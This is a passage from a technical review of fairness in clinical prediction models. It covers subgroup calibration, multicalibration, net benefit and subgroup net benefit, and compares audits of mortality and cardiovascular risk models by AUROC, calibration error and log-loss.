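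Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in the GUSTO-I trial. The models had similar overall results, but the method found errors in subgroups. The most detailed regression model understated the risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had a prolonged time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overstated the risk for 5,993 lower-risk US patients. The pattern of errors largely held up in a separate test set, but Neher and Wolfson treat the estimates as exploratory because the method selects subgroups for their large errors.

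### What calibration cannot detect

A model can be perfectly calibrated in every subgroup and still not help a doctor decide which patients within a subgroup to treat first. If it gave everyone in group A a score of 20%, the group's outcome rate, the group's ACE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5. Petersen and colleagues therefore also require similar discrimination across groups, and show that neither property implies the other. A model that scored every patient with the outcome just above 50% and everyone else just below it would rank patients perfectly but be badly miscalibrated.

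### Recalibrating each group separately

If a subgroup's curve is off the diagonal, the analyst can correct the scores without retraining the model. The mildest correction adds a constant to the log-odds of every score in the group so that the average score matches the observed event rate. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits both a and b in the equation above. Isotonic regression replaces the line with a series of steps that never go down. It could correct the scores of the 300 patients whose curve bends, which logistic recalibration would leave unchanged, but it needs more data.

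Logistic recalibration keeps the order of the scores within a group, provided b is positive, so it can change only the cross-group AUROCs.

The amount of correction needed varies. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that, in a large New York health system, logistic recalibration worked better than correcting the average alone, both overall and across patient subgroups. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* corrected the intercept and slope of four models in cohorts from Soweto, northern Sweden and the African diaspora in Europe. The expected-to-observed ratios and slopes then came close to 1 in every cohort, but an ICI of up to 2.3% remained. FINDRISK had the lowest ICI in Sweden but the highest in Soweto.

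Improving calibration within each group does not make error rates equal. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recalibrated each group separately on synthetic data for 16 diseases. The gap in true or false positive rates between groups narrowed in only 19 of 48 runs, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

*Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model as soon as they see miscalibration, without first looking for the cause. One of its examples is the Framingham heart disease model, which overstated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The team that found this replaced the original averages with local ones and did not discuss why those groups differed. Such an adjustment could later cause errors at the clinic, where scores are low because another hospital holds the newer patients' records. If the clinic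 multiplied the scores by four and the two hospitals later linked their records, the correction would turn an accurate 20% into 80%.

### Multicalibration

Recalibrating each group separately becomes awkward when groups overlap. An older woman belongs to a sex, an age band and several other groups, and their corrections can conflict. Treating every combination as its own group avoids the conflict but soon leaves too few patients in each.

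Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) proposed multicalibration for this problem. It requires a model to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, in each of a list of groups that may overlap. Their algorithm repeatedly corrects a fitted model's scores. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this algorithm.

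1. Take a set of patients with known outcomes, a list of groups, and bins of scores such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each group and each bin, collect the group's patients whose current score is in that bin. Skip the cell if it holds less than a share γ of all patients.
3. Compute Δ, the cell's outcome rate minus its average score.
4. If Δ is larger than α in either direction, add Δ to the score of every patient in the cell.
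5. Go through all the cells again, and stop when none needs a correction.

Lett and colleagues set α to 0.01 and γ to 0.001. To score a new patient, the program replays the corrections in their original order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) does this with a stored list. The loop needs bins because the condition refers to patients with a given score. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of algorithms.

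Suppose there are 100 younger women, 100 older women, 100 younger men and 100 older men, with true risks of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%. The model predicts a 20% risk for everyone. The listed groups are women, men, younger people and older people.

| After correcting | Younger women | Older women | Younger men | Older men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Women (no change needed) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
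| Men | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Younger people | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Older people | 10% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Women again | 10% | 30% | 20% | 35% |
| Men again | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The correction for older people first moves the older women from 20% to 30%, which is right. But this puts them in the same bin as the older men, and the next correction moves both groups to 35%, an error that the second pass fixes.

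The loop always ends. Correcting the scores of a share w of the patients by Δ lowers the average squared difference between score and outcome by w·Δ², which is at least γα². That average starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the loop makes at most 1/(γα²) corrections. With Lett and colleagues' settings, the limit is ten million, though real runs should need far fewer.

The result depends on the list of groups. If the true risks were instead 10% for younger women and older men and 30% for older women and younger men, then women, men, younger people and older people would each have an outcome rate of 20%. The loop would correct nothing, although every patient's score would be wrong by 10 percentage points. It would detect the errors only if the list included the combinations of age and sex.

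Lett and colleagues tested this on models that predict whether emergency patients will need admission, using 160,016 adult visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. They measured the average ECE across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender.

| | No correction | Single attributes listed | Combinations listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
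| Children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since the children's hospital had only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and ECE is inflated in such small groups. Noise is less likely to explain the improvement, because it affects the scores both before and after correction.

The largest clinical test, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021), applied an adapted version of the loop to two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures, in more than a million patients each. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly in many combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The correction cut the variance of calibration-in-the-large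 across these subgroups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for FRAX.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that the team tested the correction on patients not used to fit it, but that these patients came from the same Israeli health organisation, Clalit, and that every subgroup had at least 5,000 people. Smaller groups would be harder to correct. Several of the same researchers later tested a simpler correction, which fixes only each subgroup's average, on patients who differed from the development cohort in place and time or through migration (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025, *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*). It still reduced the average error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and the variance by 70.7%.

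### When the correction adds anything

Hansen and colleagues asked whether a well-fitted model needs multicalibration. They compared ordinary pooled training with simple recalibration of the whole population and with two multicalibration algorithms, the original loop by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer one from 2023. They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular survey, banking and mortgage data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. The results below are for MEPS, the medical spending survey, and give the smoothed calibration error in the worst subgroup.

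| Model | Pooled training only | Original loop | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

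Neither algorithm significantly improved the neural network, the random forest or the logistic regression, which were already well calibrated. The other three models improved substantially. The original loop has the same result in every row, presumably because the best setting gave it all the data, leaving none to train the base model. Its accuracy was 0.835, compared with 0.864 for the neural network alone.

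MEPS has only about 10,000 records, so part of the worst subgroup's error of 0.083 may be the small-sample inflation described above, which no correction can remove. The table is therefore better evidence that the loop did not help than that the three good models were nearly perfect.

There were exceptions. On mortgage data, where pooled training left larger errors, multicalibration reduced the worst subgroup's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for well-fitted types of model. With large image and language models, the original loop helped in five of six experiments, and in one on detecting tumours in tissue images the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that some models had little left to correct, but that correction generally lowered the error further.

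Recalibrating a model on the whole population sometimes worked almost as well as multicalibration, but it can miss errors within subgroups. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression reduced the overall calibration error of a model of laptop ownership by 64%, but reduced a measure of calibration error that also covers subgroups by only 31%.

The loop also needs patients held back from training, because a neural network often fits its training patients so closely that no errors remain there to correct. On the mortgage data, the worst subgroup's error was lowest with 40% of the training data held back, but accuracy was about two percentage points below its peak, which came with 10% held back. The number of patients required in theory grows with the fourth power of 1/α, so halving the tolerance α multiplies it by 16.

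These results fit with the much larger gains in Barda and colleagues' study, which corrected existing equations. Hansen and colleagues instead trained and tested their models on the same population. Lett and colleagues also trained their own models, and their gains were modest. So a hospital that adopts an outside equation would probably gain the most from the loop. A hospital that trains its own model should measure calibration in each subgroup on held-out patients before setting aside training data for a correction it may not need.

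## Net benefit: judging subgroup differences by the decisions they lead to

A calibration curve shows how far a subgroup's scores are from the observed rates. But an error in a score changes a patient's care only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 10% or higher, a patient whose true risk is 2% gets the same care with a score of 2% or 6%. Net benefit counts only the errors that change decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because discrimination and calibration do not directly show whether a model has clinical value, and a full decision analysis is too unwieldy for routine use.

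### Where the threshold comes from

A patient either has the outcome or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not, so there are four possible results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an invented example that scores each result on a quality-of-life scale. A healthy person scores 100 untreated and 96 treated, and an ill person scores 34 untreated and 94 treated. Treatment therefore raises an ill person's score by B = 94 − 34 = 60 points and lowers a healthy person's score by H = 100 − 96 = 4 points.

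For a patient whose probability of illness is p, treatment gains pB − (1 − p)H on average. This is zero when the odds p/(1 − p) equal H/B, which gives the threshold:

t = H / (H + B)

In the example t is 4/64, or 6.25%. Above that risk, treatment does more good than harm on average.

Compared with treating nobody, each true positive adds B and each false positive subtracts H, so the average gain over N patients is (B · TP − H · FP)/N. Dividing by B and writing t/(1 − t) for H/B gives the net benefit formula. Net benefit is the average gain per patient from using the model, in units of one true positive. A doctor who can name a threshold does not need to know B and H separately, because the threshold fixes their ratio.

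Preventive treatment needs a slightly different calculation, because a patient on treatment can still have the event. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, work this out for statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. They assume that a statin cuts everyone's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by the same proportion, which they estimate at 27.5%, and that its harms are the same at every level of risk. The benefit therefore grows with the patient's risk, and the threshold is the risk at which the benefit equals the harm. At a threshold of 7.5%, the drug lowers the risk by 0.275 × 7.5, or about 2.1 percentage points. A doctor who uses this threshold accepts treating about 48 people at that risk to prevent one event.

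### One threshold for every calibrated group

Neither calculation uses the patient's group or the group's outcome rate. If treatment has the same benefits and harms in every group, the same true risk justifies treating patients in any group. If the scores are also calibrated in each group, one score threshold is best for every group, as Pfohl and colleagues confirmed in a simulation.

If scores are miscalibrated for one group, the threshold t corresponds to a different true risk in that group, c_g(t), the value of the group's calibration curve at t. At the heart failure clinic, a rule to treat at a predicted risk of 20% would mean treating newer patients only at a true risk of 80%, though nobody had decided to be stricter with them.

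Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, found this effect in diabetes screening. They used survey data on 18,000 US adults and a screening threshold of 1.5%. A model that excluded race and ethnicity estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, who would therefore go unscreened, but close to 2% of such patients have diabetes. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, although the true figure is 1.3%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one that did them more harm than good. A model that included race and ethnicity avoided these systematic errors.

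### Calibrated net benefit

When a threshold has drifted in this way, an analyst can look up the score at which the observed rate really is t, written c⁻¹(t), and use that score as the cut-off. Pfohl and colleagues call the result calibrated net benefit:

Calibrated net benefit = TP′/N − (FP′/N) · t/(1 − t)

TP′ and FP′ are the true and false positives among patients whose score is at least c⁻¹(t). The formula still uses the odds at the original t, because the harms and benefits of treatment have not changed.

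In the earlier three-group example, group C's scores are half what they should be. Lowering its cut-off from 20% to 10% to match raises its net benefit from 0 to 0.094, the same as group A's. Group B's scores were already correct, so its calibrated net benefit is still 0.031. The difference between a group's original and calibrated net benefit is the amount it loses to miscalibration. A low calibrated net benefit has other causes, such as uninformative scores or a rare outcome.

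Calibrated net benefit assumes that someone can estimate each group's calibration curve and will act on it. Pfohl and colleagues estimated the curves and computed the net benefit on the same test patients, which slightly inflates the result, most of all in small groups. The measure is still useful for judging training methods. In their statin experiment, no alternative to pooled training raised it for any group.

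### The Pooled Cohort Equations and fixed thresholds

US doctors long used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The 2019 guidelines told them to consider at least a moderate-intensity statin at a risk of 7.5% or higher, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. Researchers who rebuilt the equations examined how two common fairness adjustments would affect decisions at those thresholds.

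They pooled six US cohort studies covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of them, and kept 10% for recalibration and 10% for testing. The groups were Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. They tried two adjustments, recalibrating the model separately in each group and adding a training penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the two thresholds. For each version, they estimated the observed risk of people whose score was exactly at a threshold.

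| Model | Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | Observed risk at a score of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt, no adjustment | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The penalty worked as intended at the 7.5% threshold, reducing the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates from 0.094 to 0.054. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822. But a doctor who followed the guidelines with this model would start statins at a true risk of about 4% and would not treat patients as high-risk until their true risk was about 44%.

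Recalibrating by group brought the observed risk closer to 7.5% in all four groups, but the standard deviation of their false negative rates rose from 0.020 to 0.038. Someone comparing only false negative rates would have concluded that recalibration made the model less fair. The researchers therefore argue that comparing error rates misleads when a guideline fixes the threshold. Even with accurate scores, a group's error rates depend on how many of its members have risks near the threshold.

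In the diabetes example, screening at a 1.5% threshold with accurate scores misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. Using those thresholds would mean screening white patients who are better off unscreened and not screening Asian patients who would benefit.

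The results at 20% are less certain than those at 7.5%, because the test set had only 2,562 people and few of them were at high risk. Among Black men, recalibration moved the observed risk at a score of 20% from 16.7% to 27.1%, which is further from the predicted 20%, but the interval around the second figure runs from about 19% to 40%. The researchers measured how far the thresholds shifted but did not calculate the resulting loss of net benefit.

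Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, report that the 2026 US guideline replaces these equations with PREVENT. According to the American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower, and the new risk bands start at 3%, 5% and 10%. With the old cut-offs, the switch would have raised the true risk at which treatment starts. Lowering the bands corrects this for the population as a whole but does not correct differences between groups. If the errors found in the Californian study of PREVENT hold near the threshold, a score of 5% means a true risk of about 3.9% for a Chinese adult and 6.0% for a white adult.

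### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit is hard to compare across groups because it cannot exceed a group's outcome rate. A perfect model has a net benefit of 0.20 in a group where 20% of patients have the outcome and 0.02 in a group where 2% do. Matos and colleagues regard this difference as expected, but it means that the group with the lowest net benefit may simply be the healthiest. Treating nobody also has a net benefit of 0 in every group, even though it does the most harm where the disease is most common.

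Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace this to the derivation of net benefit, which drops a term for the outcome rate because it is the same for every model. The term differs between groups, so they put it back. They set the scale so that an untreated patient without the outcome counts as 1 and an untreated patient with it counts as 0:

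Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ · net benefit

Here π is the group's outcome rate, and 1 − π is the group's value if nobody is treated. The weight λ is the share of the outcome's harm that treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. They suggest using the relative risk reduction from trials for λ. This is the only measure of clinical usefulness in the review by Matos and colleagues.

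Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, using data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Doctors would refer anyone with a predicted risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases, so λ is 0.58. The table gives results per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity. The last column shows the ordinary net benefit, which is the gain divided by λ.

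| Group | Subgroup net benefit, nobody referred | Subgroup net benefit with model | Gain | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 | 95 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 | 43 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 | 19 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 | 12 |

White people are the worst-served group by ordinary net benefit but the best off by subgroup net benefit. Asian people are the worst off by subgroup net benefit, although they gain the most from the model. The gap between white and Asian people shrank from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out made the model underestimate risk in the Asian group, which lost 32 of its 55 points. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but only by harming both groups.

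Most of the gap comes from the outcome rates, which don't depend on the model. Within one group, 1 − π is constant, so the model with the highest net benefit also has the highest subgroup net benefit. The new term therefore affects which group counts as worst off, but not the choice of model for that group.

### When there are not enough places

Without a limit on treatment, a hospital can use the best model and threshold for each group without reducing the benefit to any other. With a limit, it has to trade one group's benefit against another's. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this trade-off with a lung cancer model for 480,488 UK Biobank participants, divided into fifths by area deprivation. They set the threshold for a scan at a six-year risk of 1.5% and λ at 0.20, the estimated reduction in lung cancer deaths from screening.

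At that threshold the model would send 4.8% of people for a scan. It would add 5.0 points per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth and 2.1 in the next, with smaller gains elsewhere. If the hospital has scans for only 3% or 1% of people, it can raise the threshold equally for everyone, which gives the greatest total benefit, or raise it less for the most deprived fifth. The team tried pairs of thresholds between 1.5% and 10%, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else, and kept the pairs where no alternative was better both overall and for the worst-off group. Among these, the result for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 points with a 3% limit and 2.8 with a 1% limit, while the overall result varied by only 0.8 and 0.7.

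Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall differences very small, which is true out of 10,000. But the model's average gain without any limit is at most about 2.7 points, so a loss of 0.8 is at least about 30% of that. Favouring the most deprived fifth still looks worthwhile for a health service that gives priority to the worst off, though it lowers the average gain. The team leaves that choice to decision makers, who could also pay for more scans.

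### Disagreements about the threshold and the value of treatment

Any version of net benefit depends on the threshold, so analysts usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds alongside the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. A subgroup's curve has to be computed from its own patients. Wang and colleagues cite earlier advice against reading a subgroup's net benefit off the whole population's curve at the subgroup's threshold. Net benefit also simplifies the decision to treating or not treating. *The continuous net benefit*, by Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, extends the measure to decisions that vary along a continuum.

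Wang and colleagues' more basic objection is that a true positive may be worth more in one group than in another. In their quality-of-life example, treating an ill person gains 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second, while needless treatment loses 4 points in the first and 3 in the second. The ratio of gain to loss is the same, so the threshold is 6.25% in both groups. Each group has 100,000 people, half of them ill. The model correctly classifies 98% of the healthy people in both groups, but detects 90% of the ill people in the first group and 98% in the second.

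Across both groups, net benefit is 0.4693 for the model and 0.4667 for treating everyone, so the model looks better. But compared with treating everyone, using the model lowers quality of life by 1.04 points per person in the first group and raises it by 1.02 in the second, leaving people slightly worse off on average. Net benefit doesn't reflect this because it counts a true positive as one unit in each group, whether it is worth 60 quality-of-life points or 45.

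Wang and colleagues compared SCORE2, a European equation for ten-year cardiovascular risk, with treating everybody, using a risk threshold of 3%. SCORE2 raised net benefit by 0.00345 in women and lowered it by 0.00160 in men, so it did better overall. Treating everybody would be better if a true positive were worth more than 2.16 times as much in men as in women. In trials, cholesterol-lowering treatment cut major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, which suggests a ratio of about 1.87. SCORE2 therefore remains the better choice, but it would not if the reduction in women were 12%.

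The example's common threshold of 3% is hard to justify when the drug benefits men and women so differently. If its harms are the same for both sexes, a drug that works about half as well in women is worth starting only at about twice the risk, so their threshold would be nearer 5.6%. Wang and colleagues say they chose 3% only to illustrate the method. They add that the loss in men may come from miscalibration, which recalibrating the equation should remove.

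Subgroup net benefit only partly meets the objection. It allows a different λ and threshold for each group, so it can reflect a treatment that works less well in women. Its unit is the difference between an untreated person without the outcome and an untreated person with it. Wang and colleagues show that the same reversal can occur if this difference varies between groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for small groups are imprecise and that the measure does not correct for outcomes recorded less reliably in some groups.

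### Training a model to maximise net benefit

If net benefit is what matters, it seems natural to train models on it instead of log-loss. The obstacle is that net benefit changes only when a patient's score crosses the threshold. Small changes to the model usually move nobody across, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, replaced the sudden jump with a smooth curve:

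Smooth net benefit = (1/N) · Σ σ(k(sᵢ − t)) · [yᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) · t/(1 − t)]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1, so a patient near the threshold counts as partly treated. A larger k makes the curve steeper and the result closer to ordinary net benefit. Training starts from a model fitted with log-loss, raises k from 1 to 4 to 10, and keeps the version with the best ordinary net benefit. Even at k = 10 the approximation is loose, because a patient whose score is ten percentage points above the threshold counts as only 73% treated.

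Gorgels and colleagues first tested the smooth loss on 3,781 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 630 developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Logistic regression trained on log-loss had net benefits of 0.1271, 0.0967 and 0.0515 at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. Training on the smooth loss gave lower net benefits of 0.1266, 0.0948 and 0.0481.

They then used 44 general-purpose datasets, most of them at two thresholds, and left out combinations of dataset and threshold where both versions of logistic regression scored close to zero or close to perfect. The results below are averages over the remaining 59 combinations, with net benefit divided by the outcome rate.

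| Type of model | Log-loss | Smooth net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Only logistic regression improved, and the confidence interval for its gain just includes zero. It gained more on datasets where XGBoost, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, did much better than logistic regression. Gorgels and colleagues plausibly suggest that a straight-line model cannot follow a curved relationship everywhere, and that the smooth loss lets it fit the part near the threshold better while fitting the rest less well. But switching to XGBoost with ordinary log-loss raised the average by 0.108, about eleven times as much as changing the loss did.

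None of these tests compared patient subgroups, and the benchmark included no dedicated set of large medical datasets. When the team cut the training sets to as few as 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, the smooth loss lost its advantage for logistic regression (0.5542 with log-loss and 0.5505 with the smooth loss). Small subgroups have the same shortage of data, so the smooth loss is unlikely to help them much on its own.

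## One model judged by several metrics: which group comes out worst

Researchers who audit real models rarely report net benefit for each subgroup. They usually report AUROC and a calibration error, and sometimes log-loss. The group that comes out worst under a given model can depend on which of these metrics they use.

### Death in hospital at Stanford

Pfohl and colleagues studied 212,140 adults whose stay in a Stanford hospital spanned at least two calendar dates, taking one admission at random for each patient. At admission, their model estimates the patient's chance of dying during the stay. It uses only what the hospital had recorded before the day of admission, including diagnoses, medication orders, laboratory tests, age, sex, race and ethnicity. About 2.1% of the patients died.

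The baseline is a neural network trained in the ordinary way on pooled data. Pfohl and colleagues trained it on 62.5% of the patients, used 12.5% to choose the settings with the lowest average log-loss, and tested it on the remaining 25%, about 53,000 people. They resampled the test patients 1,000 times to get 95% intervals. Overall, the model had an ACE of 0.0027 (0.0012 to 0.0035) and a log-loss of 0.090.

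| Group | Patients | Died | AUROC (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 212,140 | 2.1% | 0.827 (0.81–0.83) |
| Age 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| Age 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Age 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
| Age 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| Age 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| Age 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
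| Women | 120,677 | 1.6% | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) |
| Men | 91,455 | 2.8% | 0.78 (0.77–0.86) |
| Asian | 30,551 | 2.2% | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| Black | 8,189 | 2.0% | 0.82 (0.77–0.87) |
| Hispanic | 37,299 | 1.9% | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) |
| Other race or ethnicity | 24,649 | 2.9% | 0.84 (0.81–0.86) |
| White | 111,452 | 2.0% | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |

(The upper limit for men may be a misprint, because the estimate is almost at the bottom of its interval.)

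Among racial and ethnic groups, AUROC is lowest for White patients. Their interval overlaps or touches all the others, but overlap does not rule out a difference. The gap between White and Hispanic patients is 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.015, so it is probably real, though small.

Calibration is worst for a different group, Black patients. Their ACE is 0.0065 (0.0043 to 0.011), more than twice the overall figure, and the two intervals do not overlap. Small samples inflate calibration error, which explains part of the excess. The test set had only about 2,000 Black patients, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ACE of roughly 0.0025 for them, compared with 0.0007 for White patients.

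The two metrics agree better when patients are grouped by age. The youngest and oldest bands share the lowest AUROC, and both have a high ACE, at 0.0063 (0.0053 to 0.0076) for the youngest and 0.0068 (0.0035 to 0.010) for the oldest. But the error is much larger relative to the death rate in the youngest band, where it almost equals the death rate of 0.69%, than in the oldest, where it is about a sixth of the death rate.

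Log-loss rises with the death rate largely because of how it is calculated. If a model gave every patient the death rate of their age band as a score, its log-loss would be about 0.17 for the oldest band and 0.04 for the youngest. The oldest patients would therefore probably have the worst log-loss of any age band, and the "Other" group the worst of any race or ethnicity group, mainly because more of them die. Pfohl and colleagues found essentially no relationship between the order of the groups by log-loss and their order by AUROC or calibration error.

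### Three recent audits

In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts death within 30 days of admission to intensive care. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested the model on 9,806 patients, 10.6% of whom died. They flagged a subgroup if its AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall value of 0.897, or if its average score differed from its death rate by more than two percentage points.

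The AUROC rule flagged patients aged 80 and over, whose AUROC was 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875), and patients in a mixed medical and surgical unit. The calibration rule flagged Black patients, whose average score was 2.4 percentage points too high, patients of "Other or Unknown" race, whose average score was 3.0 points too low, and patients in the less common types of unit. No group was flagged by both rules. The "Other or Unknown" group had the highest AUROC of any racial group, 0.914 (0.898 to 0.929), but the model predicted that about 13.7% of them would die, and 16.7% did. For patients aged 80 and over, the average score was only 0.3 points too low.

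The team gave no intervals for the calibration gaps. The standard error of the death rate is about 0.9 points in each of the two racial groups, so the gaps are roughly 2.7 and 3.5 standard errors. The first could still be partly due to chance, because the team checked 18 subgroups. The cut-offs are also arbitrary for subgroups close to them. The medical intensive care unit was not flagged because its AUROC was 0.8673 and the limit was 0.8669. An average gap can also hide larger errors. When the team applied its models to other hospitals, the average gaps were small, but there were overestimates of up to 16.7 points in the tenth of patients with the highest scores.

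Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, modelled cardiovascular events in 6,940 patients of a Pennsylvania health system. AUROC was 0.689 (0.662 to 0.716) for White patients and 0.712 (0.696 to 0.728) for Black patients, with overlapping intervals. The ICI was 0.015 for Black patients and between 0.008 and 0.012 for White patients, women and men. These values have no intervals, but they all fall within the interval for the overall ICI, 0.002 to 0.018. The evidence that either Black or White patients are worse off is therefore weak.

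Harris and colleagues also report that expected and observed events matched almost exactly in each group, with a ratio of 1.00. This had to happen for Black patients and for each sex, because the model has terms for Black race and for sex. An ordinary logistic regression always matches the average score to the outcome rate in such groups, at least in the patients used to fit it, and the team measured subgroup performance in those same patients. The model has no separate term for people who used both drugs, and it predicted too few events for them, with 1.21 observed for each one expected. They also had the lowest AUROC and highest ICI of the three drug-use groups, but there were only 261 of them.

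In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested the winning model from a 2020 melanoma detection competition on 10,982 images, 261 of which showed melanoma. AUROC was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients, and it did not differ significantly between women and men in either age group. On a second set of 603 images from New York, AUROC did not differ significantly between the two lightest skin types. That set included only 22 lesions from the fourth of the six skin types, three of them melanomas, and none from the two darkest, so it can't be used to assess the model's performance on dark skin.

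The team then added a calibration test that needs no list of subgroups. They trained models to predict where the classifier's scores were wrong, using age, sex, body site, hospital and the classifier's internal features, and checked the predictions on held-out images. In both datasets, the scores were significantly too high for some patients and too low for others, and age mattered more than any other patient characteristic. The test does not show which ages were affected or how large the errors were. The team also set the tolerance to zero, so with 10,982 images even a trivial error could count as significant. Because the competition ranked entries by AUROC, entrants had little reason to calibrate their scores.

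The table puts the four models side by side. A dash means that no interval or value is available.

| Model and grouping | Metric | Worst group | Value there (95% interval) | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, race and ethnicity | AUROC | White | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) | 0.827 |
| | ACE | Black | 0.0065 (0.0043–0.011) | 0.0027 |
| | Log-loss | Probably Other | – | 0.090 |
| Stanford, age | AUROC | 18–29 and 75–89 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) and 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 0.827 |
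| | ACE | 75–89 | 0.0068 (0.0035–0.010) | 0.0027 |
| | Log-loss | Probably 75–89 | – | 0.090 |
| Intensive care, race | AUROC | Hispanic or Latino | 0.878 (0.808–0.937) | 0.897 |
| | Average score minus death rate | Other or Unknown | −0.030 (–) | −0.001 |
| Intensive care, age | AUROC | 80 and over | 0.853 (0.829–0.875) | 0.897 |
| | Average score minus death rate | 65–79 | −0.005 (–) | −0.001 |
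| Stimulant users, race | AUROC | White | 0.689 (0.662–0.716) | 0.730 |
| | ICI | Black | 0.015 (–) | 0.008 |
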